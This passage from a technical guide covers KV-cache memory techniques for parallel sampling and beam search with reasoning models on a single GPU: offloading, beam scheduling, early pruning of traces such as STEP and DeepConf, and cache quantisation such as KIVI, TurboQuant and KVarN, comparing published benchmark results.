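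Models trained to attend to only part of the cache need to transfer less. *NOSA* (2025) measured a model that selected 4,000 tokens at each step from inputs of 16,000. Fewer than 20% of the selected entries changed from one step to the next, and the rest could stay on the card. With a cache as large per token as Qwen3-8B's, 16 samples would then transfer up to 1.9 GB per step and together generate at least 265 tokens per second at 32 GB/s, about the same as four ordinary samples at the halfway point of a round. Qwen3-8B doesn't have this kind of attention and would need further training to benefit.

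llama.cpp offers another approach with `--no-kv-offload`. The name is confusing, because in llama.cpp "offloading" means moving work *to* the GPU. This option keeps the cache in main memory, where the CPU computes attention, so the cache doesn't have to cross the bus. The speed then depends on main memory, which on a desktop is typically much slower than a graphics card's.

Some published results for offloading look far better. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026) reports 5.8 times the throughput for long-context workloads, and a first token after 10 seconds instead of 60. The figures come from Red Hat, which sells the software. The first token arrives sooner because the system reloads a long prompt's cache instead of repeating prefill, which saves almost nothing when the prompt is only 200 tokens.

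### Beam search and Locality-Aware Beam Scheduling

Beam search can't finish one group of candidates before starting the next, because the verifier scores every candidate, or beam, after each reasoning step. If the beams don't all fit in GPU memory, the system must either move their caches out and back between steps or recompute them.

Wang, Shiao and Yang studied this problem on an RTX 4090 in *Locality-Aware Beam Scheduling for Efficient Test-Time Compute with a Consumer-grade GPU* (MLSys 2026). The key-value cache took more than 70% of the memory at 32 beams and more than 80% at 64. Their baseline was layer-wise offloading, which, for every token, loads each layer's cache onto the GPU when the model reaches that layer. With many beams, the GPU spent about 85% of the time waiting for transfers.

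Their method makes three changes:

- *Finish a whole step before switching.* One group of beams stays on the card until it has generated all the tokens of the current reasoning step, and only then does the next group replace it. Its cache crosses the bus once per step instead of once per token. This cut the volume of transfers to less than 5% of the baseline.
- *Group siblings.* Beams that continue the same parent share a long prefix, so the system loads this prefix once for the group. This more than halved the remaining transfers.
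- *Balance the groups.* If the card holds 6 beams and there are 14, groups of 6, 6 and 2 leave no room to load the next group in advance. Groups of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 leave plenty, but need five passes. The system chooses 4, 5 and 5, which takes three passes and leaves space for one or two beams to load early.

Together these changes reduced the waiting to less than 15% of the time. The search ran 3.4 to 9.7 times faster than the baseline on OPT-6.7B, 3.6 to 8.7 times on Llama-2-7B and 4.2 to 8.0 times on Qwen-7B.

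These speedups are probably larger than a user of Qwen3-8B would see. The three models date from 2022 and 2023 and don't use grouped-query attention, so they store 512 KiB per token, 3.6 times as much as Qwen3-8B. In one setting, offloading began after only 115 tokens. Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights could hold 32 beams of about 3,800 tokens each before offloading any cache, even if the beams shared none of it. The computer's PCIe 4.0 connection also had only 8 lanes, half the usual number for a graphics card, which slowed every transfer. Layer-wise offloading is a weak baseline for this workload because it repeats nearly the same transfers for every token.

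The underlying idea still works for longer traces. Suppose a beam search with Qwen3-8B has 16 beams of 15,000 tokens and generates 500 tokens per reasoning step. At 32 GB/s, fetching for every generated token the part of the cache that does not fit in GPU memory would take about 270 seconds per step. If the beams instead run in groups of four, each beam's cache crosses the bus only once per step. These transfers take 1.1 seconds in total, compared with about 30 seconds to generate the tokens. The card has room for two groups, so the next can load while the current one runs.

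### FlashTTS and memory for a verifier

*Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FlashTTS, an extension of vLLM for verifier-guided search on a single 24 GB GPU. FlashTTS addresses the same problem without relying mainly on transfers to main memory.

FlashTTS changes the order in which the engine processes beams. Suppose beams A1 and A2 share one long prefix, B1 and B2 share another, and memory has room for only one prefix at a time. If the engine processes them in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, it has to rebuild the cache for every beam, whereas the order A1, A2, B1, B2 lets it build each prefix only once. After each beam, FlashTTS always tries to process the one that shares the most text with it, which in practice keeps siblings together.

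It also divides the cache memory unequally between the generator and the verifier. The verifier in these experiments reads a finished piece of reasoning in one pass and returns scores. Like prefill, this is limited by arithmetic speed, so extra memory for larger batches soon stops helping. Chen and colleagues found that the verifier reached 80% of its peak speed with less than 1 GB of cache, while the generator needed 5 to 10 times as much to reach 80% of its own peak.

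To find the best division, FlashTTS estimates

total time = ceil(N / V) × verifier time per batch + ceil(N / G) × generator time per batch

where V and G are the numbers of beams in each model's batch and "ceil" means rounding up. It tries every possible V, gives the remaining memory to the generator, and keeps the fastest combination. The search takes less than a millisecond. When memory is extremely short, FlashTTS can instead move the inactive model's cache to main memory, if it estimates that this would be faster.

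A third technique uses the time finished beams spend waiting for the slowest one. FlashTTS lets promising beams start their next step before the verifier has scored the current one, and discards work that turns out to be unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues tested pairs of models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with 8 to 512 beams. They define *goodput* as the average length of a beam divided by its average completion time. Goodput averaged 2.2 times that of a standard vLLM setup and ranged from 1.2 to 5.4 times. Time to completion fell by 38 to 68%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

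Starting the next step early, which is not a memory technique, was often the largest contributor to these gains. The memory techniques mattered most when little cache was available. With 1.5 GB, ordering the beams raised goodput by 58%, and adding the unequal division brought the gain to 145%. With 14 GB, most of the benefit disappeared because all the beams fit in the cache at once. The generators also used little cache per token, 28 KiB for the 1.5B model and 56 KiB for the 7B model. A search with Qwen3-8B would run short of memory with far fewer beams, so the memory techniques could matter sooner.

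In the running example, the verifier's weights take more memory than its cache. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier takes about 2.9 GiB at 16 bits, and 1 GB of cache brings the total to 3.8 GiB, a little less than one full trace of Qwen3-8B needs. With this verifier on the card, beam search therefore has room for three full traces instead of four.

Best-of-N doesn't need the verifier in memory during generation. The user can unload the generator once the samples are finished and load the verifier in its place, which also leaves room for a larger verifier. A 7-billion-parameter verifier takes about six seconds to process a 30,000-token trace on a card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Scoring all 16 traces takes about a minute and a half, plus the time to load the weights, compared with at least 30 minutes for generation.

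## Stopping weak samples before they finish

With a queue, samples wait when the cache is full, but all of them still run to the end. An engine can instead delete the least promising samples for good. This frees each deleted sample's cache, except for the shared prompt, and leaves room for the remaining samples to grow.

Stopping a sample early saves a larger share of its memory than of its tokens. A cache's *memory-time*, the bytes it holds summed over all decoding steps, rises with the square of the trace's length. Stopping a 30,000-token trace halfway saves half of its tokens but three quarters of its memory-time.

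Wrong traces also tend to be longer than correct ones. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one AIME 2025 question, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and its correct ones 35,300. A trace of 42,500 tokens uses about 45% more memory-time than one of 35,300. However, it is hard to recognise a wrong trace before it ends.

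### How STEP chooses which trace to delete

Liang and colleagues' method, STEP, judges a trace by the model's *hidden state*, the vector that comes out of the last layer at each position. It works as follows:

1. The engine starts all N samples together.
2. Whenever a sample writes a paragraph break, a small network turns the hidden state at that point into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the trace is correct.
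3. The engine keeps a running average of each trace's scores.
4. When the cache is full and the next tokens don't fit, the engine deletes the trace with the lowest average.
5. The traces that reach the end vote on the answer, with their average scores as weights.

The scoring network has two layers and, for an 8-billion-parameter model, about 2.1 million weights. These take up a few megabytes, while the 7-billion-parameter verifier described earlier needs 13.28 GiB. The network also adds almost no computation, because decoding already produces the hidden states it uses.

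To train the network, Liang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem in a set from HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. They picked 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces, and labelled every paragraph good or bad according to whether its trace was correct. These labels are crude, since an incorrect trace may contain pages of sound reasoning before its first mistake. Even so, the scores separated correct from incorrect traces after a quarter of the reasoning, and the separation became clearer as the traces went on.

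### Time and accuracy with STEP

The experiments used three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, 64 samples per question and a single 96 GB GPU. Across the models, STEP cut the time per question by 45 to 70% on average compared with a plain majority vote.

The saving was largest on tasks with long traces. With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has the same architecture as Qwen3-8B, time fell by 61% on AIME 2025, where traces averaged 26,400 tokens, and by 22% on GPQA-Diamond, where they averaged 11,400. On two benchmarks with traces of under 6,000 tokens, it fell by 8% and 16%. Short traces rarely fill the cache, so STEP deletes few of them.

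Liang and colleagues also timed the same model on HMMT 2025. With a plain vote, traces waited 1,526 seconds for memory and decoded for 1,256 seconds. With STEP, they did not wait for memory and decoded for 1,024 seconds.

While some traces waited during those 1,526 seconds, the GPU was decoding others. STEP removes the wait by stopping some traces before they finish. On HMMT problems from two years, it generated 46% fewer tokens and took 63% less time. Time probably fell more than tokens partly because STEP avoids the end of an ordinary run, when the last postponed traces decode in a small batch, and partly because it doesn't have to recompute the caches of preempted traces.

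Accuracy rose slightly, from 83.3% to 85.0% on AIME 2025 and from 70.0% to 73.3% on HMMT 2025. This gain appears to come from the weighted vote rather than the deletions. When Liang and colleagues kept all 64 traces and only weighted the votes by score, the model reached 85.0% on AIME and 75.8% on HMMT. The 4-billion-parameter model also did better on HMMT when it kept every trace (71.7%) than with deletion (70.0%). Deleting traces saves time but can slightly lower accuracy, so a user who has the time can keep every trace and use the scores only to weight the votes.

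Another test varied the share of GPU memory that vLLM could use. With 32 samples per question on HMMT 2025, accuracy was 70.0% with half of the memory and 73.3% with 90%. The three settings in between gave 68.3 to 70.0%, so accuracy did not fall steadily as memory shrank. But the benchmark has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even the smallest setting left room for about seven full traces, compared with four in the running example.

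### Token confidence in DeepConf

DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, needs no training. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to the k most likely next tokens:

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p(*j*), summed over those k tokens

DeepConf stops a trace when its average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens falls below a threshold. Confidence is high when the model assigns most of the probability to one next token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. DeepConf sets the threshold for each question by first running 16 complete traces. The stricter of its two versions keeps only traces whose lowest average would rank in the top tenth of those 16.

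With Qwen3-8B and a budget of 512 traces, the stricter version saved about 35% of the tokens on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two very similar benchmarks. It raised accuracy from 80.1% to 86.5% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 82.6% to 78.1% on AIME 2025. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to questions on which the model is "confidently wrong". The milder version, which keeps about 90% of the traces, is safer but saves fewer tokens.

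Confidence early in a trace is also a poor predictor of its quality. When Fu and colleagues kept only the tenth of traces with the highest confidence over their first 10% of tokens, average accuracy across models and benchmarks fell from 83.0% to 81.9%. The opening of a trace mostly restates the problem and lays out a plan, and it hardly differs between good and bad traces.

DeepConf's score may largely measure trace length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Given a correct and a wrong trace of the same MATH-500 problem, the score ranked the correct one higher 58.5% of the time, while choosing the shorter trace was right 71.5% of the time. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score did no better than chance. Part of the reason is statistical, because confidence drifts slowly and its lowest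 point therefore tends to be lower in a longer trace, even if the reasoning is equally good.

Mallappa also simulated early stopping with half the budget of a full 16-trace vote. On MATH-500, the best stopping rule reached 88.4% accuracy, while a vote over fewer complete traces reached 90.0%. Cutting every trace at a fixed length did far worse because it removed long traces that would have reached correct answers. Mallappa tested a small model on easy problems, while Fu and colleagues report gains with larger models on harder problems, so the audit doesn't refute their results. It does show that a stopping method should have to outperform simply drawing fewer samples.

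### Similarity between traces in Slim-SC and DeepPrune

Slim-SC and DeepPrune are designed to avoid duplicated work. Slim-SC, from Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), splits each trace into thoughts at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then uses a small text model to turn each thought into a vector. If thoughts in two traces are nearly identical, it deletes one of the traces. The checks begin after about a minute because most traces start similarly.

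With a 14-billion-parameter model, Slim-SC cut the time on AIME 2024 from 942 to 536 seconds and average cache use from 56% to 46% of the available memory, with accuracy unchanged at 82.2%. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, deleting traces at random lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 77.8%, while Slim-SC kept it between 82.2% and 84.4%.

Deleting similar traces can help a vote, even though a vote depends on traces agreeing, because it removes more wrong votes than correct ones. Hong and colleagues found that both traces were wrong in 45% of the most similar pairs and both were right in 30%. In the other 25%, one trace was right and the other wrong, so deleting one at random can remove a correct vote.

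*DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether two unfinished traces will reach the same answer. The researchers found that more than 80% of pairs do. A text-similarity model that compared the first 700 tokens of each trace predicted agreement barely better than chance, so they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model as a judge. DeepPrune groups traces that the judge expects to agree, and normally lets at most 20 traces from the largest group finish and vote.

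Tu and colleagues' method cut token use by 52 to 92% compared with a vote over 512 traces. Accuracy on AIME held up in most cases, but on GPQA-Diamond it fell from 66.2% to 63.1% for the 8B DeepSeek model. Any method that finishes so few traces would achieve much of the same saving. An ordinary vote over 20 traces would use about 96% fewer tokens than one over 512, but Tu and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

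Liang and colleagues ran STEP, DeepConf and Slim-SC under the same conditions with the 8B DeepSeek model. The waiting and decoding times are from HMMT 2025, and DeepConf's times include those for its 16 complete traces.

| Method | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Time per question on AIME 2025 | Waiting | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83.3% | 2,259 s | 1,526 s | 1,256 s |
| Slim-SC | 83.3% | 1,960 s | 1,155 s | 983 s |
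| DeepConf | 81.7% | 1,475 s | 263 s | 1,406 s |
| STEP | 85.0% | 891 s | 0 s | 1,024 s |

Slim-SC spent the least time decoding but still had a long wait, because it deletes traces when they are similar, whether or not memory is full. STEP has the advantage of using memory as the trigger for deletion. This advantage doesn't depend on STEP's scorer, so an engine could combine the same trigger with another score.

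### Copying strong traces into the freed places

STEP doesn't replace the traces it deletes, so the pool keeps shrinking. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, an older statistical technique, keeps the number of samples constant:

1. Run N samples for a stretch of tokens.
2. Give each a weight that reflects how promising it looks.
3. Draw N times at random from the current samples, in proportion to their weights. A strong sample may appear several times, and a weak one may disappear.
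4. Let the copies continue separately.

*Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies this to language models. The method favours traces to which the model itself assigns a high probability, so it needs no trained scorer. When it copies a trace, it rearranges the stored caches to match, which avoids recomputing the text so far. It reached 80.6% on MATH-500, and 95% of the questions finished within 73.7 seconds. An earlier sequential method that targets the same kind of distribution needed 1,318 seconds. This comparison shows the benefit of running in parallel, but it doesn't show a saving over ordinary parallel sampling.

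Whether copying saves memory depends on the engine. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes an implementation for the Hugging Face library that rearranges the cache by sample, so each copy gets its own full cache. In a paged engine, a copy can share its parent's blocks, just as samples share the blocks of a common prompt.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this sharing in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*. Their method, Gambit, uses STEP's scorer to regularly replace the 16 lowest-scoring of 256 traces with branches from the 16 highest-scoring. On one hard AIME question, 6.2% of independent traces were correct, compared with 87.5% of 64 continuations from the highest-scoring half-finished trace. They chose this question as an illustration, and the average gains are much smaller. With the 8B DeepSeek model, Gambit scored 85.8% on AIME 2025, while STEP and a plain vote both scored 83.3%. On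 HMMT 2025, Gambit and STEP both scored 75.8%.

Copying can also leave the pool with many versions of the same mistake. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this collapse to overconfident early scores. A common warning sign is a small effective sample size, which is calculated like the effective number of answers in a vote, but using each trace's share of the total weight instead of each answer's share of the samples. It approaches 1 when one trace holds nearly all the weight. Wang and colleagues found that a low minimum effective sample size during a run strongly predicted a wrong answer. To limit this problem, Gambit branches only from traces with at least 12,000 tokens, because earlier scores are too noisy.

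### Objections to deleting samples

STEP's scorer must be trained for each model because hidden states differ between models. At 268 tokens per second, the card in the running example would take more than eight days to generate ten thousand traces of 20,000 tokens each, and sorting out enough correct and incorrect traces takes more time. A user can avoid this by choosing a model that already has a scorer. Yang and colleagues reused STEP's scorers for the same three models, including the 8B DeepSeek model, which needs as much memory as Qwen3-8B. The scorer for the DeepSeek model should still be checked with 4-bit weights, because quantisation changes the hidden states. STEP also requires a modified version of vLLM.

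A more basic objection is that early deletion can remove a rare correct answer. If one of 16 traces is correct and only four finish, random deletion keeps the correct one 25% of the time. This matters a great deal when unit tests pick the answer, but little in majority voting, where a single correct trace would usually lose anyway. Random resampling partly addresses the problem, because a low-scoring trace still has some chance of surviving. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), such methods improved 4 to 16 times faster with added samples than search that always keeps the top scorers.

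Another option is to finish one trace from each of DeepPrune's groups instead of many from the largest. With Qwen3-32B, this produced at least one correct answer on 96.7% of AIME 2025 questions and generated about 94,000 tokens per question, not counting the judge's work. But when Tu and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.63 to 0.5, so that more traces counted as duplicates, that share fell to 70%.

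Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program can compare. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that code and long-form writing would need another way to combine the surviving traces. Tests could do this for code, but the scorer would still need to be trained on code and checked to make sure it doesn't delete the rare program that passes.

### Early stopping on the 24 GB card

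If 16 samples start together on the 24 GB card with 4-bit weights, they fill the cache after about 7,600 tokens each, as in the preemption example. Memory was similarly tight in Liang and colleagues' setup, where 64 samples of the 8B model would fill a 96 GB card at roughly 8,000 tokens each. But their card can hold about 16 full traces at the end, while the 24 GB card can hold only four.

If every trace runs to 30,000 tokens, STEP would have 12 of the 16 samples left at 10,000 tokens, 8 at 15,000, 6 at 20,000 and 4 at the end. The table compares this with other plans, at a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s.

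| Plan | Minimum time | Finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 samples, no deletion | 7.5 minutes | 4 |
| 10 samples with STEP | 9.8 minutes | 4 |
| 16 samples with STEP | 10.4 minutes | 4 |
| 16 samples in four rounds | 30 minutes | 16 |

STEP therefore leaves the number of full traces that fit in memory unchanged, but replaces four arbitrary traces with four selected ones. This takes about 40% more time, in which ordinary sampling would produce between one and two more answers. If a single trace is correct 30% of the time and reliable tests pick the answer, STEP beats ordinary sampling over the same time only if its surviving traces are correct at least 39% of the time. A user can check this on a few dozen questions with known answers.

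The outlook is better when trace lengths vary. If they are spread evenly between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, about 11 of the 16 samples would finish and STEP would delete about five. About four of those five would be deleted before they reached 10,000 tokens, when the scores are still unreliable by Yang and colleagues' standard. Starting with ten samples instead of 16 delays the first deletion until at least 12,000 tokens. With 8-bit weights, starting with eight has the same effect.

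DeepConf suits this card poorly. It must complete 16 traces before it can stop any, which takes four rounds, or half an hour, and by then most of the answers needed for a vote are available. DeepPrune's judge would take up 7.5 GiB at 16-bit precision, almost as much as two full traces, although the user could unload it once it has compared the traces' openings. Slim-SC needs only a small text model, which can run on the CPU, but with so few samples it will find few close duplicates to delete.

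## Storing the cache at lower precision

The earlier calculations used 16 bits for each number in the cache. Cache quantisation rounds these numbers to 8 bits or fewer, which makes room for more samples without stopping any early. It can also shorten each decoding step, because the GPU reads less data. But attention then uses slightly inaccurate keys and values, and over a long trace these small errors can change the answer.

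### Scale, zero point and rounding error

Most methods divide the cache into small groups of numbers. The software stores each number *x* as a whole number of *b* bits, along with two figures for the whole group:

zero point = smallest number in the group

scale = (largest − smallest) / (2^*b* − 1)

stored number = round((*x* − zero point) / scale)

To recover a number, the software multiplies the stored number by the scale and adds the zero point.

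For example, a group might contain the values −0.6, 0.13, 0.4 and 0.9. With 2 bits, the stored numbers run from 0 to 3, the zero point is −0.6 and the scale is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The software stores 0, 1, 2 and 3 and recovers −0.6, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so 0.13 becomes −0.1. With 4 bits, the scale is 0.1 and the software recovers 0.13 as 0.1. The error is never more than half the scale.

A single large number can make the others in its group less accurate. If the last number were 8.4 instead of 0.9, the 2-bit scale would be 3, and the other three numbers would all be decoded as −0.6.

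The scale and zero point take up memory too, usually 16 bits each. With groups of 64 numbers, they add 32 / 64 = 0.5 bits per number, so Li counts a *b*-bit cache as *b* + 0.5 bits. Groups of 32 add 1 bit per number, and groups of 128 add 0.25. Smaller groups reduce rounding error but save less memory.

### Keys by channel, values by token

A key or value vector in Qwen3-8B has 128 positions, or channels. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed that keys and values need to be grouped differently for quantization.

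In the key cache, a few channels hold very large numbers for every token. If a group consists of numbers from one token's key, the large numbers increase the group's scale, and the smaller numbers lose precision. KIVI instead groups the numbers in one channel across 32 consecutive tokens, so the channels with large numbers don't affect the scales of the others.

The value cache has no such channels, but attention averages values over tokens and gives most of the weight to a few of them. KIVI therefore groups numbers within one token's value vector, which keeps each token's rounding errors within that token. Errors in tokens with small attention weights then have almost no effect on the output.

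The choice of groups matters most at 2 bits. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, Llama-2-13B scored 66.4 with a 16-bit cache and 63.5 with KIVI's grouping at 2 bits. Grouping both keys and values by token gave 52.9, and grouping values by channel gave less than 3. At 4 bits, grouping both by token did not lower the score.

KIVI quantizes keys in channel groups that each span 32 tokens, so new keys stay at full precision until their group is complete. It keeps the keys and values of up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits. Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that this window was crucial on harder tasks such as GSM8K. In Qwen3-8B, the window takes only 18 MiB per sample.

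### How many samples fit at 8 and 4 bits

The usual 8-bit format in vLLM is FP8, a floating-point format in which every number has its own exponent. By default it needs no group scales, so each number takes exactly 8 bits. The 4-bit row in the table assumes groups of 64 and a window of 128 tokens kept at 16 bits. The last column gives the time for 16 full traces with 4-bit weights at 1,000 GB/s, calculated with the formula for running in rounds.

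| Cache precision | One full trace (GiB) | Full traces that fit with 16 / 8 / 4-bit weights | Minimum time for 16 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.12 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 30 minutes |
| 8 bits | 2.06 | 3 / 6 / 8 | 15 minutes |
| 4 bits (4.5 with scales) | 1.17 | 6 / 11 / 14 | 11 minutes |

An 8-bit cache cuts the time in half because it halves both the number of rounds and the data read for each sample. Going from 8 to 4 bits saves much less, because sixteen traces still need two rounds and reading the weights now takes over half the time.

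A smaller cache also makes larger models practical. With 8-bit weights, Qwen3-14B leaves room for one full trace if the cache is 16-bit and three if it is 8-bit, which is enough for a small vote.

### Rotating vectors before rounding

Rotating the vectors is another way to deal with large channels. Suppose a vector has two channels, 8.4 and 0.4. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives 5.7 and 6.2. The vector's length stays the same, but neither number is now much larger than the other. If the software rotates the queries in the same way, their dot products with the keys don't change.

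*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) applies a random rotation to every vector. With 128 channels, each rotated number then follows nearly the same bell curve, whatever the original vector looked like. One fixed table of rounding levels therefore works for all vectors, and the software needs only each vector's length, without a scale or zero point for each group.

For a vector of length 1, the expected squared error is about 0.117 at 2 bits, 0.03 at 3 bits and 0.009 at 4 bits. The team proved that this error is at most about 2.7 times the lowest that any method can guarantee. A second version of TurboQuant uses one of the bits to correct the remaining error, so that attention scores are right on average.

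The paper reports no loss of quality at 3.5 bits and a slight loss at 2.5. Google's announcement went further and described 3-bit caches that required no training, according to TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain*. But the paper's cache experiments tested tasks with long inputs, such as finding a sentence hidden in a document, and long reasoning places different demands on the cache.

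### Errors that build up over a trace

When a model reads a document, it can compute all the keys and values exactly and round them afterwards. During decoding, each new token reads a cache that is already rounded, so its own keys and values in the next layer are slightly wrong even before they are rounded. Later tokens then read those rounded values. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on Qwen3-4B and found that it grows with the length of the text.

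They also found that a few large errors do most of the damage. Replacing the worst 5% of rounded numbers with the originals improved the model's predictions more than replacing the other 95%, even though the 95% contained more squared error. To find the cause, the team split the error in a key into two parts:

‖*K* − *K*′‖² = (‖*K*‖ − ‖*K*′‖)² + 2‖*K*‖‖*K*′‖(1 − cos θ)

Here *K* is the original key, *K*′ is the rounded one and θ is the angle between them. The first part is the error in length and the second is the error in direction. The largest errors were mostly in length. A key that is too long or too short gives its token too much or too little weight, and the error carries into everything the model computes from it.

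KVarN, from Huawei, corrects this in three steps:

1. It rotates each vector.
2. After every 128 tokens, it repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the new block until all tokens and all channels vary by the same amount.
3. It rounds the block and stores the extra scales, for a total of about 2.3 bits per number.

The rescaling took 1.9 milliseconds for each block, while generating the 128 tokens took 1,050.

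On AIME 2024, where traces averaged about 12,500 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 61.1% with a 16-bit cache, 60.0% with KVarN and 55.5% with KIVI at 2 bits. These differences are uncertain because they come from only three runs of 30 questions. MATH-500 is more informative because it has 500 questions. KVarN lost 3.4 points there with Qwen3-4B, but only 0.1 with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The paper's description of KVarN as nearly lossless therefore fits Phi-4 better than Qwen3-4B.

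### Lowering precision as the trace grows

Memory reserved for a 30,000-token trace is mostly empty at the start. *PM-KVQ* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this space to keep the cache at higher precision early on. It stores the cache at 16 bits until the sample's share of memory is full, then converts it to 8 bits, and later to 4 and finally 2 as the share fills again. If the share can hold just 32,000 tokens at 2 bits, the cache stays at 16 bits for the first 4,000 tokens, at 8 bits up to 8,000 and at 4 bits up to 16,000, ignoring the memory used by the quantization scales. The cache for a trace that ends after 10,000 tokens therefore never drops below 4 bits.

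Accuracy depends on how the numbers are rounded during conversion. With a 4-bit cache, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 38.3% on AIME 2024 with proper rounding, but only 12.1% when the lower half of each stored number was cut off. PM-KVQ also gives more bits to the layers where rounding does the most harm.

PM-KVQ stores short traces at higher precision to fill the memory they leave free. With parallel sampling, the engine then can't use that memory for other samples, a drawback the paper doesn't measure. The method therefore suits a plan that reserves enough memory for every sample to reach full length anyway.

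### The dispute over TurboQuant

TurboQuant received far more attention than other cache methods, and researchers soon challenged its claims. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Gao, the first author of an earlier method called RaBitQ, made three complaints:

- Both methods rotate vectors at random before rounding them, but the TurboQuant paper does not acknowledge the similarity.
- The paper calls RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal", although the RaBitQ team had proved that they match the best possible rate.
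- The speed comparison ran TurboQuant on a data-centre GPU and a Python translation of RaBitQ on a single processor core.

Gao quotes an email in which a TurboQuant team member confirms the single-core setup. The team replied that random rotation is a standard technique and that they could not cite every paper that uses it. According to Gao, they agreed to address the other two points, but only after the conference that had accepted their paper. According to besthub.dev's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, they also maintained that speed was irrelevant to their main claim.

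Others question TurboQuant's accuracy. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), by the developers of the older EDEN method, shows that TurboQuant's first stage is a special case of EDEN. In its comparison, 2-bit EDEN was more accurate than 3-bit two-stage TurboQuant. Dettmers (2026), a researcher known for work on quantisation, wrote that attempts to replicate the TurboQuant paper had failed.

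Gao's complaints are mainly about credit and fairness. They have little bearing on whether a 3-bit cache works for long reasoning, and direct tests are a better guide to that.

### Independent tests in vLLM

In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of Red Hat, which contributes to vLLM, tested vLLM's built-in version of TurboQuant. Their reasoning tests used AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an 8-bit FP8 cache kept more than 98% of the original accuracy and 4-bit TurboQuant kept 96%. With 3-bit keys, accuracy dropped by about 20 points, and by about 4 points even on MATH-500, the easiest of the four. MiniMax-M2.7, a much larger model, lost up to about 8 points with 3-bit keys.

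TurboQuant was also slower. It converts the cache back to 16 bits before each attention calculation, while vLLM's FP8 mode does the calculation in 8 bits. On two models, FP8 matched the 16-bit cache's throughput, and TurboQuant reached 66 to 80% of it. A slowdown of that size would cancel the four minutes that a 4-bit cache saves over an 8-bit one in the running example. But the throughput tests generated at most 512 tokens per request, so they are weak evidence about the speed of long traces.

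TurboQuant did better when memory was the bottleneck. During a burst of requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the slowest first tokens took about 17 seconds to arrive with a 16-bit cache, under 3.5 with TurboQuant and about 1.3 with FP8. AMD has since optimised TurboQuant for its own GPUs and describes it as especially effective for agents with long histories. Those agents benefit from keeping old prompts in memory, but the running example gains little from that.

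Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues examined the 8-bit format in more detail in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*. On the same Qwen3-30B model, with traces that often ran to tens of thousands of tokens, the format lowered average accuracy by at most 1 to 2 points. On Qwen3.5-27B, the loss was at most 0.7 points.

Their tests also uncovered a serious bug. On Nvidia's H100, FP8 reduced accuracy at finding a sentence in a 128,000-token document from 91% to 13%, because the chip lost precision when it added up the attention results over so many tokens. A correction to the attention code brought accuracy back to 89%. The problem becomes severe at around 100,000 tokens, so traces of 30,000 are less at risk, but how well an 8-bit cache works still depends on the software that reads it.

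### Where the losses become large

The table shows long-reasoning results from the KVarN and PM-KVQ papers. Traces in the Qwen3-4B rows averaged 12,400 to 13,600 tokens. In the other rows, the limit was 32,768 tokens.

| Method and bits | Model | Benchmark | 16-bit cache | Quantised cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI, 4 bits | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 61.1% | 48.9% |
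| KIVI, 2 bits | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 61.1% | 55.5% |
| KVarN, 2 bits | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 68.1% | 48.1% |
| PM-KVQ, 2 bits at the end | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| PM-KVQ, 2 bits at the end | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 67.7% | 49.8% |

Storing the cache at 4 bits usually lowers accuracy by a few points. Li tested KIVI at 4 bits on three models, including Qwen3-8B, and accuracy stayed within 5.5 points of the full cache. Below 4 bits, losses of 10 to 20 points are common and depend heavily on the method and the model. Liu, Li and colleagues tried two other 2-bit methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, and both scored 0% on AIME 2024.

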